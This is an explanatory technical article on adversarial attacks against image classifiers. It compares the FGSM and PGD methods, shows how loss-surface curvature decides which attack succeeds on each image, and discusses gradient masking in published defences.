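# Shared vulnerability to FGSM and PGD in image classifiers

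## The two attacks and the four possible outcomes for an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or the digit 7. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, functions whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice.

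Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the whole picture in a single step, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Both attacks start from a source image, an unaltered picture that the model classifies correctly. For each source image, either both attacks work, only FGSM works, only PGD works, or neither works.

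### Loss, input gradient and budget

A digital image $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. After rescaling, each lies between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for every class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y$ is the correct class, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of $y$. It is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows as the probability falls.

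During training, backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the optimizer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute how the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening that pixel slightly raises the loss.

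The attacker also needs a limit, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping in a different photograph. The usual limit is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. This is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes and the L-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is its biggest entry, ignoring sign. All pixels may change by the full $\varepsilon$ at once. Goodfellow and colleagues motivated this rule by the precision of image files. With 8 bits per value, a file cannot record differences below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to them. Most experiments allow larger changes, commonly 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale handwritten digits.

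Small changes can matter because they add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If each pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.01$, the score rises by about 0.96, although each pixel value moves by only about 3% of its range.

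### How each attack builds its image

FGSM applies this reasoning to a neural network by treating the loss as if it were a weighted sum of the pixels near $x$:

$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a nonzero entry moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. In practice the attacker then clips the result to the valid range from 0 to 1. The attack requires one gradient computation.

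PGD repeats a smaller version of the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $t$ is the step number. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that differs from its source-image value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the $\varepsilon$ limit, and a further clip keeps it in the valid range. The starting point $x^0$ is usually a random point within the $\varepsilon$ limit, so that the attack does not depend wholly on the gradient at the source image. With one step of size $\varepsilon$ and no random start, PGD is FGSM. An intermediate version, the basic iterative method from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), takes many steps but starts from the source image.

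"PGD" therefore names a family of attacks, and the settings can determine whether a given image is misclassified. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. A network they had trained on attacked images kept 93.2% accuracy against one such run per image and 90.4% against 20 runs from different random starts, so the starting point mattered for some images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and trying at least ten starts.

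PGD's step size times its number of steps also limits how far it can move a pixel. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran PGD on MNIST with 20 steps of 0.01, a total of 0.20, at budgets up to 0.30. At the largest budget, a pixel that starts 0.30 from its original value in the wrong direction cannot get back to that value, while FGSM moves it the full 0.30 in the harmful direction. PGD still fooled the model more often than FGSM in their test, but on a single image, a run this short could fail where FGSM succeeds simply because its steps add up to too little movement.

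### Score margin and minimum perturbation

Both attacks push the loss up, but success depends on a different quantity, the score margin:

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')$$

This is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and the model misclassifies $x'$ when it is negative. A higher loss usually comes with a smaller margin, but not always. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example with two altered versions of one source image at a budget of 8/255. In the first version, the correct class scores 1.438 and the highest-scoring wrong class 1.036, so the margin is +0.402 and the attack has failed, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the scores are 2.864 and 3.367, so the margin is −0.503 and the attack has succeeded, yet the loss is only 1.057. The failed attack leaves the correct class with a lower probability (30% against 35%), but it spreads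 the probability it removed across several wrong classes, so none of them scores higher than the correct class.

The score margin describes the model's output at one point. How far an image lies from trouble is a separate matter, and its measure is the minimum perturbation, the smallest change that alters the model's answer:

$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_\infty : \text{the model's answer for } x+\delta \text{ differs from its answer for } x\}$$

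For a linear model with two classes and margin $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, a change of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, this gives $r(x) = m(x)/\|w\|_1$. FGSM achieves this maximum reduction. The gradient signs are the same at every step of PGD, so with enough steps it arrives at the same image, and the two attacks always succeed or fail together on such a model. Any disagreement between properly run attacks must come from curvature, the way the gradient changes as the image changes.

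No such formula exists for deep networks. A network is robust at $x$ if the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere inside the budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that checking this exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) likewise treats the exact distance to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, as intractable in general. Researchers instead estimate this distance by attacking the network. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, define it for each image and model, then estimate it as the smallest budget at which FGSM changes the answer.

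Such an estimate can only be too high, because the attack may have missed a smaller successful change. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured this error on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for a program to prove the true minimum. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), an iterative method that searches for a small successful change. On the ordinarily trained network, in the runs where the proof finished, C&W needed an average change of 0.042, while the proven minimum averaged 0.038. In many individual cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the change C&W found. An image with those average values would survive C&W at a budget of 0.04 but still have an adversarial example within that budget.

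### Four outcomes

For a given model and budget, the fooled set of an attack is the set of source images $x$ that the model classifies correctly but misclassifies after the attack alters them. With two attacks, each source image falls into one of four groups.

| Outcome | FGSM's altered image | PGD's altered image | Minimum perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | misclassified | misclassified | at most ε |
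| Only PGD succeeds | classified correctly | misclassified | at most ε |
| Only FGSM succeeds | misclassified | classified correctly | at most ε |
| Neither succeeds | classified correctly | classified correctly | unknown |

If either attack succeeds, an adversarial example exists within the budget. In this strict sense, images where only one attack works are as vulnerable as those where both do; the other attack just failed to find an adversarial example. If both attacks fail, the image may still be vulnerable. *E-Globe* (2026), which compares PGD with a method for bounding the worst case inside the budget, found that PGD's bounds were loose and that PGD gave no valid bound for images where it found no adversarial example. The "neither" group mixes images that are safe at this budget with images whose adversarial examples only a better attack would find.

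Although PGD is the stronger attack, it can fail on an image where FGSM succeeds, which puts that image in the "only FGSM" group. PGD may never reach the point where FGSM lands, and the example from Liu and colleagues shows that an attack can reach a higher loss while the correct class still ranks first. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, and when they do worse, the most likely explanation is an error in the iterative attack. This rule is about success rates, so a few "only FGSM" images are compatible with a sound PGD run, but a large group of them is a reason to check its settings.

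"Fooled by both" describes a source image for a particular model, budget and set of attack settings. FGSM and PGD make two different altered images from that source, and the model may give them different wrong labels. Even two PGD runs from different random starts typically produce altered images that are far apart.

If some perturbation within a budget $\varepsilon$ causes an image to be misclassified, that perturbation is still allowed under a larger budget. But FGSM always uses the whole budget, so it can move an image into a wrong class's region at a small $\varepsilon$ and overshoot into a correctly classified region at a larger one. An image may therefore leave FGSM's fooled set as the budget grows. Kurakin and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are consistent with this. FGSM halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network even at the smallest budgets,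 and accuracy then stayed roughly level until $\varepsilon$ reached 32 on the 0–255 scale. Their curves show only total accuracy, so we can only infer how many individual images switched back.

### Joint success, transfer and average rates

Whether two attacks fool one model on the same images is easy to confuse with two other things that experiments report far more often.

The most common measure is the average success rate, which can leave the overlap between the two attacks uncertain. Hummel and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.15 fell from 98.63% to 60.20% under FGSM and to 32.47% under PGD. If the images the model already got wrong stayed wrong, FGSM fooled it on about 38% of the test set and PGD on about 66%, so the share fooled by both could be anywhere between 6% and 38%. At a budget of 0.30, accuracy was 1.72% under FGSM and 0.41% under PGD, so under the same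 assumption at least 96% of the test set must have been fooled by both. A steady average across runs also doesn't show that the same images were fooled each time. Five random starts gave PGD accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54% at the 0.15 budget, but the set of fooled images could still have differed somewhat between them.

Identifying which images each attack fools requires a record of the outcome for each image. Liu and colleagues recorded these outcomes for PGD and C&W, each with a budget of 8/255, on a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images. Both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the dataset, only PGD on 1.84% and only C&W on 1.57%. The attacks therefore disagreed on 3.4% of the images, which could not be determined from their overall success rates of 56.55% and 56.28%. Because the comparison covered two strong iterative attacks and did not include FGSM, its small disagreement cannot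 be used to estimate the difference between FGSM and PGD.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a form of per-example reporting that counts an image against the model if any attack in the test succeeds on it. The resulting figure is right for judging a defence, but it can mislead here because shared vulnerability concerns only the images on which both FGSM and PGD succeed.

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on one network, the surrogate model, and tries the same altered picture on another, the target model. White-box success means fooling the model whose gradients the attack used. Mądry and colleagues tested both on a CIFAR-10 network that was trained on attacked images and had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. White-box attacks at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale cut its accuracy to 56.1% with FGSM and 50.0% with seven-step PGD. When they made the examples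 on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, accuracy stayed at 85.6% and 86.0%, so both attacks did almost no damage and PGD was no longer the stronger attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) deliberately separates the two kinds of success by using adversarial examples built to fool the attacked model but transfer as little as possible.

A source image can also be vulnerable on several models when the attacker makes a new altered version for each. Raina and Gales call such images universally attackable. A source image can have this property across a set of models even if each altered version fools only the model it was made on.

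## How the loss surface around an image decides which attack succeeds

FGSM works well only if the gradient at the source image is still accurate where its single step ends. PGD can change direction because it recomputes the gradient at each step. Whether the two attacks both succeed or both fail on an image therefore depends on how much the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget and on how large a score margin they must overcome.

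### A linear margin

On a two-class model with a linear margin, $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, FGSM reduces the margin by the largest possible amount, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so it succeeds when $m(x) < \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Changing pixel $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the margin by $w_i\delta_i$ regardless of the other pixels, so the attacker can find the best overall change by choosing the best change for each pixel separately.

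Given enough steps, PGD produces the same adversarial image as FGSM, so both attacks succeed on the same source images. PGD needs $\varepsilon/\alpha$ steps of size $\alpha$ when it starts from the source image, and at most twice as many from a random start. The two adversarial images still match after clipping to the valid brightness range, because clipping shortens the same pixels' moves by the same amount in both attacks.

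Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on a model of this kind, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. At a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They did not run PGD on it, but the argument above implies that PGD could not fool the model on any image where FGSM fails.

With three or more classes, FGSM and PGD no longer tie exactly, even if every score is linear. The loss gradient is a mixture of directions, one for each wrong class, weighted by the classes' current probabilities. As an attack shifts probability from one wrong class to another, some of the gradient's components can change sign.

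### Adding curvature

In a neural network the slope of the margin changes from place to place. Write $g$ for the gradient of the margin at the source image and $H$ for its Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ moves. For a small change $\delta$,

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

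With two classes the loss rises whenever the margin falls, so FGSM's change is $\varepsilon s$ with $s = -\operatorname{sign}(g)$. Putting that into the formula shows that FGSM succeeds, to this approximation, when

$$m(x) < \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, s^{\top} H s$$

The first term on the right is the linear argument again, and the second corrects it. If $s^{\top}Hs$ is positive, the margin falls more slowly along the step than the initial slope predicts, and may start to rise. If it is negative, FGSM does better than the slope predicts. The quantity sums $s_i s_j H_{ij}$ over all pairs of pixels, so FGSM can fail even when each pixel's change would lower the margin on its own, because two such changes may raise it when combined.

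Doubling the perturbation budget doubles the linear gain in loss but quadruples the second-order correction, so FGSM and PGD should agree more often at small budgets than at large ones on the same model.

The formula also accounts for overshooting. Let $G = \|g\|_1$ and $q = s^{\top}Hs$, with $q$ positive. Along FGSM's line the margin is a parabola with its lowest point at $\varepsilon = G/q$. If $G^2 \le 2qm$, the parabola never drops below zero and FGSM fails at every budget. Otherwise FGSM succeeds only between the two budgets

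$$\varepsilon = \frac{G \pm \sqrt{G^2 - 2qm}}{q}$$

and an image leaves its fooled set once the budget passes the upper one.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, the attacker changes them by $a$ and $b$, and the budget is 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. Let the margin be

$$m(a,b) = 1 - a - 0.1b + c\,ab$$

At the source image the margin is 1 and the gradient is $(-1, -0.1)$, so $\|g\|_1 = 1.1$ and FGSM moves to $(1, 1)$. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the two pixels interact, and $s^{\top}Hs = 2c$. FGSM therefore succeeds when $1 < 1.1 - c$, or $c < 0.1$.

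At $c = 0.05$ the margin at $(1,1)$ is −0.05, so FGSM succeeds. Both slopes stay negative everywhere within the budget, so PGD increases both pixels at every step, ends at the same point, and also succeeds.

At $c = 0.5$ the gradient at the source image is the same as before, and FGSM makes the same move. This time it lands on a margin of +0.4 and fails. PGD with steps of 0.25 takes another route:

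| Step | $(a, b)$ | Margin | Slope for $a$ | Slope for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.100 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.756 | −0.875 | +0.025 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.500 | −1.000 | +0.150 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.181 | −1.125 | +0.275 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | −0.200 | −1.250 | +0.400 |

After one step, the slope for $b$ has changed sign, so PGD reverses the direction in which it changes that pixel and crosses the boundary on the fourth step. If it continues, it reaches $(1, -1)$, where the margin is −0.4, the lowest in the budget.

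FGSM does poorly here partly because the sign function discards the size of each slope. The slope for $b$ was a tenth of the slope for $a$ and changed sign almost immediately, but FGSM moved $b$ as far as $a$.

The interaction brings the boundary closer, reducing the minimum perturbation from about 0.95 at $c = 0.05$ to about 0.78 at $c = 0.5$. The smaller perturbation moves $a$ up and $b$ down. The interaction also makes FGSM worse at finding the boundary, and by the parabola test FGSM fails at every budget when $c = 0.5$. This failure does not mean that the second image is safer.

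### How straight real loss surfaces are

The evidence from trained networks mostly concerns the loss, because the attacks follow its gradient. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the curvature of the loss around 100 random test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the curvature along the surface's main directions. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at edges, so their exact second derivatives can be zero almost everywhere even though the gradient jumps from piece to piece. They therefore compared gradients a finite distance apart.

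The loss surface of an ordinarily trained network curved sharply in a few directions and little in the rest. Further training on adversarial examples, a short form of adversarial training, greatly reduced the curvature and narrowed the gap in accuracy between FGSM and PGD. At a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. These differences imply that at least 37.8% of the test images survived FGSM but not PGD on the original network, compared with at least 4.1% on the retrained one.

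Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that an adversarially trained network is harder to fool, yet a simple attack on it works nearly as well as a complex one.

Their result sits awkwardly beside the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The two can both hold, because they compare different things. A network has to be only roughly linear for thousands of small pixel changes to add up, and FGSM did fool the ordinary network on more than half of the test images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ask what happens when the loss and its gradient at the image stay fixed and only the curvature varies. For two classes and a quadratic loss, they prove that the minimum perturbation $r^*$, which they measure by ordinary straight-line distance, satisfies

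$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

In this formula, $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $c$ is the extra loss needed for misclassification, and $\nu$ is the largest curvature. With $\|g\| = c = 1$, the guaranteed distance is 1 when the surface is nearly flat and 0.5 when $\nu = 4$. A matching upper bound also shrinks as $\nu$ grows. The distance for the two-pixel image also fell, from 0.95 to 0.78.

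They also tested the link between curvature and vulnerability by training a network with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial training. The penalty raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries (2026)*, which measures the curvature of the decision boundary instead of the loss, also finds that curvature and adversarial vulnerability rise together.

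Some curvature in the loss, however, does not separate FGSM from PGD. The logarithm bends the loss even where the margin is linear. That bend lies along the gradient, so it changes the gradient's length but none of its signs, and both attacks take the same steps as they would without it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how closely the gradient lined up with the direction of greatest curvature, on a scale where 1 means parallel. The average rose from 0.43 before adversarial training to 0.90 after it. Much of the curvature left in the adversarially trained network is therefore probably of this kind, though they used the numbers to judge how tight their bounds were, not to draw this conclusion.

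#### The error of the linear prediction

A more direct test is to compare the loss at a changed image with the value that the original gradient predicts. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the largest such error within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\,\big|$$

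The error $\gamma$ was estimated with a 50-step search on CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. It was on the order of 10 for networks trained on adversarial images made with one or two PGD steps, and on the order of 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Because the loss is a logarithm, an error of 10 means the predicted probability of the correct class is off by a factor of about 22,000, while an error of 0.1 means it is off by about 10%.

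The definition limits how far PGD can outdo FGSM on a single image. FGSM's loss is at least the highest linear prediction minus $\gamma$, and no image within the budget has a loss above that prediction plus $\gamma$, so PGD's loss can exceed FGSM's by at most $2\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the probability of the correct class under PGD is at least 82% of its probability under FGSM, but if $\gamma$ is 10, the limit is too loose to be useful.

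The same reasoning applies to the margin $m$ of a two-class model. Suppose the margin stays within $\gamma_m$ of its linear prediction throughout the budget. FGSM must succeed when $m < \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \gamma_m$, and both attacks must fail when $m > \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \gamma_m$. If PGD succeeds on an image and FGSM fails, the image's margin must therefore lie between these bounds. A more linear surface brings the bounds closer together, which is consistent with the small gap between the attacks on adversarially trained networks. Qin and colleagues tracked $\gamma$ over the course of training, so their curves do not show how many images have margins in this range.

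In one experiment, deliberately straightening the loss surface brought the results of weak and strong attacks closer together. A CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training kept 56.76% accuracy under the weakest attack tested and 48.79% under the strongest, which tries every wrong class in turn. A network of the same design, trained with a penalty on $\gamma$, kept 54.24% and 51.13%, so the gap shrank from about 8 points to about 3. Even the weakest attack took 20 steps, so the experiment supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks.

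#### How far the gradient turns

FGSM's success depends only on the gradient's signs staying the same near the image, so some researchers measure the gradient's direction and ignore its size. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) compares the gradient at the source image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. Its measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18, a common image network, had an alignment of 0.85 with random weights. During adversarial training with FGSM at 8/255, the alignment was about 0.95, and PGD's average loss was at most 1.05 times FGSM's. The alignment then fell to 0.05 within one pass through the data, in a failure known as catastrophic overfitting, and results under FGSM no longer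 predicted results under PGD well.

The researchers traced the cause in a much smaller network, with one layer and four filters (small patterns that the network compares with each patch of the image). After the same kind of failure, one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified fine noise. On an unaltered image, most of its outputs were below zero, and the network replaces such outputs with zero. Slight random noise pushed nearly half of them above zero, and each of these then contributed to the gradient. When the researchers set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

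However, measuring the gradient at random points may make it look steadier than it is along the path an attack takes. In another test on 512 CIFAR-10 images, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the error of the linear prediction for FGSM's change with the error for a random change that also moved every pixel by 8/255. The error was much higher for FGSM's change, on both an ordinary and a PGD-trained network.

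In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) measured the cosine between successive gradients during 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The models were small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale pictures of clothing. On a model adversarially trained at a budget of 0.1, the cosine between the first two gradients averaged 0.758, with a standard deviation of 0.208 across images. On a model trained at 0.2, it averaged 0.198, with a standard deviation of 0.300. The second model was still more robust, keeping 68.24% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.2, against 8.35% for the first.

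A steady gradient, then, does not make an image vulnerable, and an unsteady one does not make it safe. A formula from Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, suggests why the more robust model scored so low. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $v$, they show that

$$1 - \text{cosine} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left\|\left(\frac{Hv}{\|g\|}\right)_{\perp g}\right\|^2$$

where $g$ and $H$ now belong to the loss and the subscript keeps only the part perpendicular to $g$. Curvature along the gradient drops out, as it should. The division by $\|g\|$ means that on a nearly flat surface a little curvature can swing the gradient right round. Such a swing hardly matters for the outcome, since neither attack can gain much loss there anyway. Durgule also suspects a flatter surface, but he did not report gradient sizes, so this remains a guess.

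The standard deviations also matter because most published curvature figures are averages over a whole model, while the success condition applies to each image separately. With a value of 0.758 ± 0.208, the gradient may barely turn on some images and turn a long way on others in the same network.

#### Data and budget

The loss surface is also straighter for some images than for others. While training their networks, Teymourian and colleagues used a quadratic model like the one above to estimate the best length for a single sign step, capped at twice the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the estimate stayed at the cap after a few early batches, so they judged the surface close enough to linear. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, the estimate kept changing and was often below the cap. Both networks were trained with a method designed to avoid sharp curvature, and the estimate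 pooled many images.

In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) adapted a robust Swin transformer, a type of image network, to the Caltech256 photograph collection and attacked it with FGSM and seven-step PGD at budgets up to 32/255. As the budget grew, FGSM's loss became a smaller fraction of PGD's, as the $\varepsilon^2$ term predicts. However, they trained a separate model for each budget, so differences between the models may account for part of the trend.

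### PGD's path on images it cannot fool

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that when PGD fails to fool the classifier, it often ends up in a loop instead of settling on one final image.

This happens because the step size is fixed. Without a random start, and with steps of $\varepsilon/4$, each pixel's change can take only nine values from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Each altered image depends only on the one before it, so if PGD ever returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same sequence from there and no later step can succeed.

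When the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the budget, PGD can get stuck in a loop. Most pixels reach their limits, and the projection keeps them there, but the best value for another pixel may lie between two of the nine allowed values. PGD steps past the best value, the slope reverses, and PGD steps back, repeating this indefinitely. Doldo and colleagues often saw loops of two images and sometimes longer ones, always at the edge of the budget.

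In one run on a CIFAR-10 model, PGD alternated between two images, and the cosine between successive sign patterns settled near 0.7. Since every entry is +1 or −1, this means about 15% of the pixel values were moving back and forth. The rest kept the same sign and must have been at their limits. The gradient around that image was therefore steady for most pixels, and only a minority kept PGD moving.

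The researchers ran up to 1,000 steps per image on 12 models built to resist attack, at 4/255 on ImageNet and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They stopped a run as soon as it succeeded or repeated an image. For images that PGD did not fool, the median run length was:

| Models | Median steps on images that survived |
|---|---|
| Eight of the 12 | 33 to 88 |
| One ImageNet and one CIFAR-10 model | 578 and 442 |
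| Two CIFAR-100 models | 1,000 (the limit) |

Looping is thus common without being universal. On the last two models PGD was usually still visiting new images when the run ended.

PGD succeeded far sooner on the images it did fool, with a median of three steps on 11 of the models, two on the other, and three on an ordinary ImageNet network. Three steps of $\varepsilon/4$ move no pixel by more than $0.75\varepsilon$, so at least half of the fooled images had a minimum perturbation of that size or less. If the gradient signs stay the same over those three steps, PGD produces the same perturbation as FGSM with a budget of $0.75\varepsilon$, and FGSM probably fools many of these images at the full budget too. However, Doldo and colleagues did not run FGSM, and its full step can overshoot and fail on an image that is misclassified at $0.75\varepsilon$.

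A loop proves only that PGD will never succeed from that start with that step size. On the seven CIFAR models, the researchers used the time saved to jump to a new random start whenever a loop appeared, which lowered the models' accuracy under attack by at most 0.34 percentage points. A stronger combination of attacks found more adversarial examples, and its accuracy figures differed from PGD's by up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. So some images on which PGD fails, whether it loops or runs out of steps, do have adversarial examples within the budget.

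## When FGSM and PGD disagree sharply

PGD can get stuck and fail on an image where FGSM succeeds. Training can also produce the opposite, a network that almost always resists FGSM but never resists PGD. In either case, both attacks succeed on few or no images, even when nearly every image has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

### How one large step can beat many small ones

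Suppose an attack moves every pixel in FGSM's direction, and the score margin depends on how much of the budget it has used:

| Share of budget used | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score margin | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The margin changes linearly between these points. FGSM jumps to the end and succeeds. PGD with steps of $\varepsilon/4$ first reaches 0.25, where the margin is about 0.56, and then 0.5, where it is 0.40. At that point the margin is rising, so the gradient signs reverse and PGD alternates between these two positions. Smaller steps bring it nearer the bottom of the dip, but the margin there is still 0.3. FGSM's success is also fragile, because with a 10% smaller budget it would reach a margin of +0.07 and fail.

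The second-order formula for the margin cannot produce this outcome along a single line. A parabola turns only once, so if it falls at first and ends below zero, small enough steps will cross zero on the way. FGSM can succeed where PGD fails along a line only if the margin turns at least twice.

In this example, the gradient changes sign at every pixel at once. In a real image, the signs usually change at different points, so PGD can leave the line and go around the bump. This is probably one reason it seldom does worse than FGSM.

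A random start moves PGD very little along FGSM's direction, because it shifts each pixel independently and the shifts mostly cancel. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the average shift in that direction has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3 \times 3072}$, or about 1% of the budget, so PGD will almost never start beyond a bump at 70% of the budget. A random start can still help by moving the run sideways, to a place where the bump is lower or absent.

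### Why this result points to a failed search

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a many-step PGD run that fools fewer images than FGSM has probably become stuck at a local optimum, like the dip above.

They include this result among several signs of gradient masking, a condition in which the gradient misleads attacks although adversarial examples exist nearby:

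| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack has more gradient information |
| An attack without access to the model's gradients beats one with access | The better-informed attacker could have run the same attack |
| Some images survive an unlimited budget | The attacker could swap in a picture of another class |
| A much larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every change allowed before is still allowed |
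| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | Following the gradient should work better than guessing |

Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not identify every case. They examined nine published defences and found that seven depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, using attacks designed to get around the problem.

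Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, consider FGSM results useful only as a possible warning of gradient masking, especially when FGSM finds adversarial examples that multi-step attacks miss. They defeated all 13 defences they studied. One had a much rougher loss surface than the example above. In each layer, the network kept only the largest outputs and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could switch many outputs on or off. The loss stayed roughly constant over a very small distance and then jumped, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, the network's accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the 13.1% its designers had reported.

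PGD can also fail badly when it outperforms FGSM, so this normal ranking does not establish that PGD has found all the adversarial examples it could. Another defence combined several networks, and FGSM did worse against it than the iterative attacks. Its designers used only ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack from three starting points lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the source image, lowered it to 0%.

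### Ballots that PGD could not alter

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. They trained image classifiers to decide whether the small oval beside a candidate's name on a scanned ballot was blank or filled in. None of the classifiers had a defence against attacks. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, a ResNet-20, on images it classified correctly before the attack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and here it used a different loss.

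| Budget | FGSM | PGD | APGD with the margin as its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 92.4% | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace a filled oval with a blank one, so every image has an adversarial example. PGD and two other iterative attacks that used the standard loss found none. Because PGD fooled no images, every image that FGSM fooled belongs in the FGSM-only group. At 64/255, that group contained half the images.

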